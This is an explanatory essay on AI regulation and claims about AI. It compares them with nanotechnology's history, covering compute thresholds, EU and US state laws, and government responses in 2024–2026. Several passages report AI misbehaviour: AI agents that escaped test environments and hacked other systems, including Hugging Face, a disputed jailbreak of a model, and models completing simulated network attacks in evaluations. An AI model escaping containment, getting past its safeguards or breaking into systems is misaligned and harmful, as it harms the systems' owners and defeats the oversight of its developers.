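Three of the eight claims overestimated AI and two underestimated it. These are well-known claims, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often people exaggerate. But the first two rows have no close match in nanotechnology's record. The nearest is probably Smalley's doubt about mechanical control of chemistry, which a few laboratory experiments later weakened, though nobody has turned those experiments into a product that millions of people use.

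### Testing the product

AI claims are easier to check than nanotechnology claims were, largely because companies often sell the very ability they advertise. If a company says its model can fix software, anyone with an account can try it. When Clinton described materials ten times as strong as steel in 2000, his listeners had nothing to test. The trillion-dollar forecast was harder still to judge, even 13 years later.

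This weakens the fifth premise for claims about what AI can do now. The EPA had little way to check the NNI's "unique phenomena" itself, but an agency that doubts a claim about a released AI model can run the model or read the results from several firms that have already run it.

Testers can get very different results from the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores on a benchmark in which models explore unfamiliar environments and work out the rules. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. With software that also preserved the model's internal reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. OpenAI's announcement gave the higher score, which was accurate, but a customer whose software discarded the reasoning might have got the weaker performance.

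Customers also care about reliability, which accuracy doesn't measure. In work that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring it separately for AI agents. Two agents might each complete 80% of a firm's tasks. If one always fails at the same kind of task, the firm can give that work to a person. But somebody has to check everything if the other fails unpredictably, so it saves far less work.

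No outsider can test a model that a company hasn't released, or a prediction about a model that nobody has built. Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies predict a century of progress in the next few years. These predictions are promissory in Klaessig's sense, and about as hard to check as the claims about Drexler's assemblers were. The nanotechnology precedent therefore fits predictions about future AI much better than claims about models already on sale.

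### From ability to use

People may draw a false conclusion about the economy from a true claim about what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this distinction in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate *invention*, meaning new methods such as large language models, from *innovation*, meaning the products that firms build with those methods. People then have to adopt the products, and organisations have to change how they work to get the full benefit. Each stage can move only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

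In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable. The word is slightly unfortunate, because they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They also warned readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them. Their argument is about what happens after a model becomes capable, so a new model's performance neither confirms nor refutes it. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the same idea, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a language model as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation, with a "big gap" between models and products.

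The economic evidence so far is compatible with their view. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. But these figures measure the effect of spending on AI, much of which goes to imports. Furman found the evidence that AI makes other work more productive "debatable and not large".

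Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, also describes people taking up generative AI in such a normal way that it is almost boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, 2026). Neither observation shows whether this is a slow revolution or the early stage of a fast one, since the figures would be small in both cases.

By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how far AI might advance. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor and colleagues called advanced AI transformative but held that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, would set the pace. In medicine, for example,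 clinical trials take years even if AI finds promising drugs quickly, so they want to know which parts of drug testing people could safely speed up.

The best reply is *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger theahura, who thinks the disagreement depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, AI can also reorganise companies, without being limited by slow human managers. Theahura suggests this could happen if companies pay people to let themselves be recorded doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings.

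This is a strong reply where the obstacle is a shortage of skill. A new firm that runs mostly on AI might also overtake an old one that fails to reorganise. The reply is weaker where the obstacle is time or permission. Doctors still have to wait to see whether a patient's cancer comes back, and a hospital won't hand decisions over to AI until it knows who is liable for mistakes. Theahura is probably right that AI can learn many of the tasks Narayanan and Kapoor treat as bottlenecks, but some delays would remain even if AI did those tasks faster.

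Nanotechnology had long delays even when the science was sound. Quantum dots took about three decades to get from the laboratory to ordinary televisions. If AI has a similar delay, even a much shorter one, disappointing productivity figures in the next few years won't mean that the claims about its abilities in mathematics or programming were false. They would be evidence against promises that those abilities would transform the economy by then.

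## What AI rules use to decide whom they cover

Lawmakers who want to control dangerous AI models face much the same problem as the officials who had to define nanomaterials. They often can't tell which models are dangerous until somebody tests them, so they need a simpler way to decide who must test. The EU chose particle size for powders. For AI, the EU and three American states have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

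Particle size worked tolerably as a regulatory trigger where it led to a safety assessment, as it does under REACH, and badly where officials only collected the names of old pigments. We can check whether AI law repeats that mistake by asking whether each trigger corresponds to the harm, what it wrongly covers, what it misses, and how easily officials can revise it.

### Counting operations

Third Way, a Washington think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The laws count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

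A language model learns by predicting the next token in a very large amount of text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The usual estimate is therefore

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

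6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses "systemic risk". With 120 billion parameters, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The company could also cross it by training the smaller model on 17 trillion tokens.

The larger model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the smaller one, and the same is true of powders on either side of the 50% line. Treating such similar cases differently matters less if officials can make exceptions.

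### Europe's two lines

The lower threshold in the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP of training compute, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must document how it built the model, help firms that build on the model understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

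The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It chose this measure because compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data into one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The draft threshold was a tenth of the final one, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had built for research, were not typical of what the law should cover.

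This compute threshold allows exceptions, unlike the EU's definition of a nanomaterial. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, and a versatile model can count even if it is below the threshold.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced ones. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

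A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this group. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so objecting doesn't delay them. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the group, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, the usual way of adapting a model, at less than 1% of the original compute. The rule therefore exempts nearly every small firm that adapts a model, but also someone who uses a little fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training.

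### Three states and one number

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its training compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose group took in more than $500 million the year before must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

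A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escapes control.

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought in California's two tests. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and makes large developers register and pay a share of the scheme's running costs.

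Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same tests. It is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which is different from checking whether the model is safe.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Applies from |
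|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Testing, reducing risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Model reports, incident reports, risk framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, plus registration and fees | January 2027 |
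| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar, plus a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

A bipartisan House draft bill would override the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide whom it covers.

### Who is above the line

The American number comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed that line, and sees "no strong technical basis" for the definitions that followed. The Commission admitted much the same about 100 nanometres in 2011. But the 10²⁶ threshold had a sensible purpose in 2023, which was to make companies tell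 the government if they built a model larger than any on sale. It serves that purpose less well as more models pass it.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count of three is probably too low, because all three models came out in 2025 and outsiders have to estimate training compute, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders can't measure it by using the model, in the way that a laboratory can measure the particles in a powder it buys.

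Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and calls the duties on harmless ones a "compliance tax". This burden would probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can train many of them under a single risk framework. The revenue test also exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Still, if the threshold doesn't change, some ordinary models will legally be "frontier models" by 2030. Unlike the EU's rules, the state laws include no procedure for showing that a large model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

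### What the count misses

The revenue test also has a gap, because a new laboratory might raise billions of dollars from investors and train an enormous model before it sells anything. It would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a risk framework.

The bigger gaps are in the compute test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's latest models were below the California line in October 2025, although US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar American models. They may well have been below the European line too. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to

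6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or a third of the EU's upper threshold. Weak safeguards don't make a model capable of causing a catastrophe. But they matter more as the abilities behind them grow, and training compute doesn't measure them at all.

A developer can also get around the count by training a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of such answers takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about one eight-hundredth of the American threshold. The small model won't match the large one on everything, but it may be able to do much of what the large one can.

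New York's original law had a separate test for distilled models. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped it because developers could use other techniques to make small, powerful models. In Europe, a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). Its provider must therefore meet the documentation duties, but doesn't have to do the safety testing unless the Commission designates the model.

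The count also leaves out the work a model does when it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 1,000-token answer takes

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

If the user lets the model reason for a million tokens, or try the problem a thousand times and keep the best attempt, it uses a thousand times as much compute. It may then solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute is still 9 × 10²⁴. The software around the model also affects its performance. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model, with the same training compute.

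Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the EU, US and British thresholds attaches any duty to the computing a model does when answering. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined score that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and answering compute. This would track ability better, but a developer can't know before release how much answering compute its customers will use. A law using the score would need to set a standard amount of answering compute, and some users would exceed it.

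Finally, developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a new model with that ability would fall below the American threshold.

### Why use compute at all?

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are only needed to select who gets a closer look. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, calls them an "excellent initial filter" and recommends pairing them with tests of what models can do. Ansari criticises the thresholds but also considers them a useful first screen.

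A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows in time whether it will have to prepare a risk assessment. Large training runs are also expensive, so the companies a compute threshold covers can usually afford to comply. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would be more closely tied to the harm, but every developer would have to test for those abilities to find out whether the law applied. Andrew Maynard's list of ten attributes for nanomaterials had the same drawback.

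The requirements that apply after the first screen are mostly encouraging. The EU requires tests and measures to reduce the risks, which makes its upper tier more like REACH than like the French register. State laws leave more to the companies. A large company must assess catastrophic risks, but it chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. California's legislature found that the major developers already voluntarily published frameworks for doing this, so the extra cost is probably modest. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, supports this approach. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

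Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper recommends rules for the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI, like those governments already apply to banks and insurers. This would handle distillation and long reasoning better, because a company's duties would cover whatever it built. It would do little about dangerous models from small companies. When California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted.

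### Moving the line

The European Commission can change its thresholds without a new law, and *Article 51* requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The upper threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the July 2026 text. The Commission may not act promptly, since it took eleven years to revise its definition of a nanomaterial.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. New York's new AI office will recommend updates beginning in 2028.

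Maldonado wants Congress to direct a federal agency to define the regulated category by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. That is a good idea if the agency measures the capabilities directly. But Maldonado also wants the category to stay small and follow the most advanced models, which can conflict with measuring danger. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. Raising the training-compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations would keep the number of regulated models low, but it might exempt some dangerous ones.

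### Rules triggered by use

The AI Act's "high-risk" duties depend on what a system is for, rather than on compute. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, marking exams and helping to control a medical device. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

This trigger follows the harm more closely than a compute threshold does. A small program that unfairly rejects job applicants can do a lot of damage, and no compute threshold would catch it. The list of uses is still a proxy, because some hiring software is harmless. The Act therefore exempts systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. The trigger can also miss harmful uses that are not on the list or that the provider never intended. The Commission can add uses within the areas the Act already covers, but adding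 a new area requires new legislation.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting these duties for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. This is a forecast, and the nanotechnology forecasts were often very inaccurate.

Nobody has paid for full compliance with these duties yet, because the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also postpones any protection the rules would provide, even if they are well targeted.

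The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated sexual images of children. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban's trigger is almost the harm itself. A compute threshold would be useless because a small image model on a home computer can make these pictures. The ban is unlikely to catch much by mistake, although there may be disputes over consent or image tools with many legitimate uses. It will be hard to enforce against people who run such models privately, and legislators would have to amend the Act again to cover a different kind of abuse.

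Lawmakers could write such a precise ban because the harm was already familiar. They can't wait for the same kind of evidence about a model that might help cause a pandemic. A compute threshold is cruder, but it can trigger safety checks before anybody is hurt, and a government can have both kinds of rule. Maldonado makes a similar point about discrimination and surveillance, which American states handle through separate laws on how people use AI.

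AI legislators have therefore repeated part of the nanotechnology error by using a round number from an earlier document as a proxy for danger. The effect so far has been quite different from that of the French register, because the higher compute thresholds cover few models and lead to at least some assessment of risk. Their main fault now is that they miss too much, though the American threshold may also cover too much if it is still at 10²⁶ when 200 models have crossed it.

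## What has moved governments to act on AI

Lawmakers who set compute thresholds relied on forecasts of what future models might do. If those forecasts were inflated, AI regulation could go wrong in the way that people who cite the nanotechnology precedent predict. But governments have also responded to real events. American attorneys general have sued over deaths, and the European Commission has questioned companies about break-ins.

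Six episodes give a rough idea of whether claims or incidents do more to move governments to act on AI. An incident here is anything an AI system did outside its developer's own tests, whether or not it hurt anybody. Laboratory tests can make a claim about danger more believable, but they are still evidence about what might happen.

### A bill based on forecasts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, wanted developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and extremely costly cyberattacks, neither of which AI had caused. Supporters relied mostly on the opinions of experts, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Tests provided a little evidence too. That September, OpenAI rated its new o1 model a "medium" risk for biological weapons because it could help experts, though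 not novices, with planning.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that month. Besides worrying about smaller models, he objected that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence of where the technology was heading. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report helped to shape SB 53, a law with weaker duties that he signed a year later. Forecasts therefore led to a law in 2025, but only after the 2024 bill had failed and the issue had been studied further. Nothing equivalent happened with nanotechnology, since Congress responded to the fear of self-replicating machines by requesting a study.

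### Mythos and the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected companies and agencies could use it at first, to repair their own systems. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June executive order on AI to this announcement.

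Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model sound powerful. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that other sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

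The British government had its own test results. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving quickly. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos on two simulated company networks. It reported that this version completed an attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete an attack on the second network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

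Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two models were equally good at the first network and had nine successes between them, Mythos would lead by at least this much by chance almost one time in five. The networks were also small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The tests therefore support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better than earlier models, but give much less support to the idea that it was far better than every other model.

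President Trump nearly signed an executive order on AI in May. The White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

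Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

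This trigger follows the harm more closely than training compute does. But outsiders can't check a classified test, and a developer can decline to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes. The order responded to a claim about danger that had some independent evidence behind it, not to an attack using Mythos.

### The export controls

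Ten days later, on 12 June, the government moved from requests to an order. A Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everybody. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

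According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had apparently found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that GPT-5.5 could find them too.

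Nobody published the demonstration, so outsiders can't say who was right about how serious it was. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have invented complaints. Both sides seem to accept that somebody had got past the safeguards, at least in a narrow way, but they disputed how much that mattered. The episode therefore involved both an incident and a claim about its importance.

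Even if the jailbreak was serious, it was a poor trigger for government action, because officials can't use a defect that every model has to decide which models to withdraw. Anthropic argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule against models with narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Reddie also considers perfect resistance unattainable.

On 26 June the department let certain American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had shut out foreign cyber defenders and safety institutes, including people who might have tested the models. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. Axios' *The hidden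 risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreign customers might conclude they shouldn't depend on American AI.

Politics may also explain why officials singled out Anthropic in June. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security found no clear reason for singling out the company. If hacking ability had been the only concern, officials would probably have restricted GPT-5.5 too, but Rozenshtein reports that they had no plans to restrict comparable models.

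Two weeks later, though, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and officials reportedly approved a wider launch on 8 July. This suggests that the worry about hacking was real and extended beyond one company. The old quarrel may still help explain why Anthropic got an order rather than a request.

Critics with different politics have called the result licensing in all but name, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress, the free-market R Street Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Companies can still legally release a model without approval, but after June, few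 would want to.

### Chatbots and their users

State attorneys general have mostly acted in response to reports of deaths and injuries. Forty-two of them wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards and testing, citing suicides and other harms (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such harms. The incidents it cited included an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Rohrer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*).

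The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. OpenAI denies responsibility for a university shooting and says the chatbot only supplied factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, Tech Policy Press reported. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and although conversation logs can show what the chatbot wrote, they can't show what a user would have done without it.

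In these suits, the states accuse OpenAI of an unusual kind of exaggeration, making its product sound safer than it was. The argument from nanotechnology barely addresses exaggeration of this kind.

### Agents that got out

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The victims in OpenAI's case included Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

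The evidence that the Hugging Face breach happened is strong, because it comes from companies with good reason to keep quiet about it. Parekh (2026), summarising New York Times reporting in *AI*, writes that the breach fell into a legal grey area because the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. The Act's drafters presumably expected the danger to come from models that people could buy, but some of it came from unreleased models.

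### A suit built on warnings

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

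Those warnings may help show what the leaders believed while they were selling the technology, but they are much weaker evidence that the belief is true. The court has not ruled, so the case is still only an attempt to move a government.

| Episode | Main evidence at the time | Result by early December 2026 | Driven by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Expert forecasts and a few tests | Veto; lighter law in 2025 | Claims |
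| US order, June 2026 | Anthropic's announcement and independent hacking tests | Voluntary early access | Claims |
| Export controls, June 2026 | A jailbreak whose seriousness both sides disputed | Both models withdrawn, then restored by 1 July | Both |
| State suits, from June 2026 | Deaths and injuries; disputed cause | Before the courts | Incidents |
| EU inquiries, autumn 2026 | The companies' own disclosures | Questions; formal investigations planned | Incidents |
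| Suit to halt development, November 2026 | Warnings by company leaders | Before the court | Claims |

Neither explanation covers everything. We also can't infer from six well-known cases how often governments respond to claims, and another author might reasonably classify some of them differently. Still, frightening claims have clearly influenced AI policy more than grey goo influenced the rules for nanomaterials. Worries about catastrophe led one legislature to pass a bill, and a milder version later became law. The White House responded to narrower claims about hacking that came with test results.

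### Are people exaggerating the danger?

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that AI safety is an engineering problem that AI companies are well placed to solve, and that alarm about AI is itself harmful. In *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, a collection prepared with extensive help from AI, Maynard (2026) compares this view with the history of other technologies.

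Huang is right that the companies know their systems best, and containing an agent is an engineering problem, but the engineers best placed to solve it let agents escape. Among these six episodes, the export controls are the best example of alarm doing harm, because they took a product away from its users overnight. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos had probably made officials more nervous, but the immediate cause of the controls was a reported jailbreak, which people could worry about without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

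The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) begins with failed prophecies, such as the supposed Mayan prediction for 2012, and concludes that AI companies should regulate themselves. The failed prophecies show that people are too ready to predict the end of the world, but not that every such prediction is wrong, because nobody would survive to write about a correct one. The better test is whether there is specific evidence for the danger, which predictions based on calendars lacked.

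The column reports that several AI chief executives agreed in September that companies should do more about safety, but it acknowledges that "acting in unison" is harder than agreeing. Self-regulation is difficult because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a common reason to have a law.

The writer Michael Lind doubts self-regulation too, though he thinks the fear is overblown. His *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, had both just said something similar. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, and says there is "no 'one' AI" to regulate.

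Tim Harper made a similar complaint about nanotechnology. It made sense for sunscreen and computer chips, which have little in common except the nanoscale size of their components. It works less well for a general-purpose model. The same Fable 5 that repairs a company's software could help somebody break into it, so separate laws for each industry would each have to deal with the same model.

The state suits support Lind, since Florida is using ordinary law on negligence, defective products and unfair trade. The export controls count against him. Those laws were written mainly to control goods and information that cross borders, but Fable 5 stays on Anthropic's servers and users access it remotely. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access because it was so doubtful that existing law covered it.

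### The gains from sounding dangerous

Some also suspect that AI companies themselves exaggerate the danger. Investors may conclude that a model capable of bringing down a bank must be very good. Heavy rules might also burden new competitors more than the large companies that helped write them.

Companies can clearly gain this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public in 2026. But not all of the companies' behaviour fits a plan to do so. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against the May order. Florida accuses OpenAI of hiding danger to make money, whereas the usual charge is that companies exaggerate it. Anthropic fits the suspicion best, since it publicised the danger of Mythos and wants governments to be able to block unsafe models. Yet it then lost its two best products for nearly three weeks, and the November suit now uses its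 leaders' warnings against it.

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for outside tests, but it can't replace them. British testers found that Mythos had improved at hacking, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, worries about critics who accept a promoter's claims about a technology and turn them into a warning. He coined the word "criti-hype" for this in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. For example, when a company boasts that its product can control people's minds and a critic denounces it for doing so, both assume that the product works. Critics of nanotechnology did this when they adopted Drexler's idea of assemblers and warned of the dangers.

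One test for criti-hype is whether the criticism would still hold if the product were less impressive than its maker says. Florida's mostly would, because a much less capable chatbot could still encourage a suicidal person. So would the EU's questions about agents that have already broken into something. The June order would lose much of its purpose if Mythos were bad at hacking, but testers had checked its hacking ability. The November suit is the most vulnerable to this test, because its case for a halt depends heavily on the defendants' own predictions. Vinsel's warning applies well there, but a promoter's claim can be both self-serving and true, so the warning is a reason to look for independent evidence.

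### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Many critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

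The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more in every case. This is good evidence against the simple version of the fear, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms. We can't infer much from it about the effects of years of news coverage, because each participant read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards.

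It is even weaker evidence about legislators. Voters can worry about two issues at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill has to postpone another, and each bill also needs staff, witnesses and votes. Extinction warnings could therefore push present harms off the legislative agenda even if they don't reduce anyone's concern about those harms.

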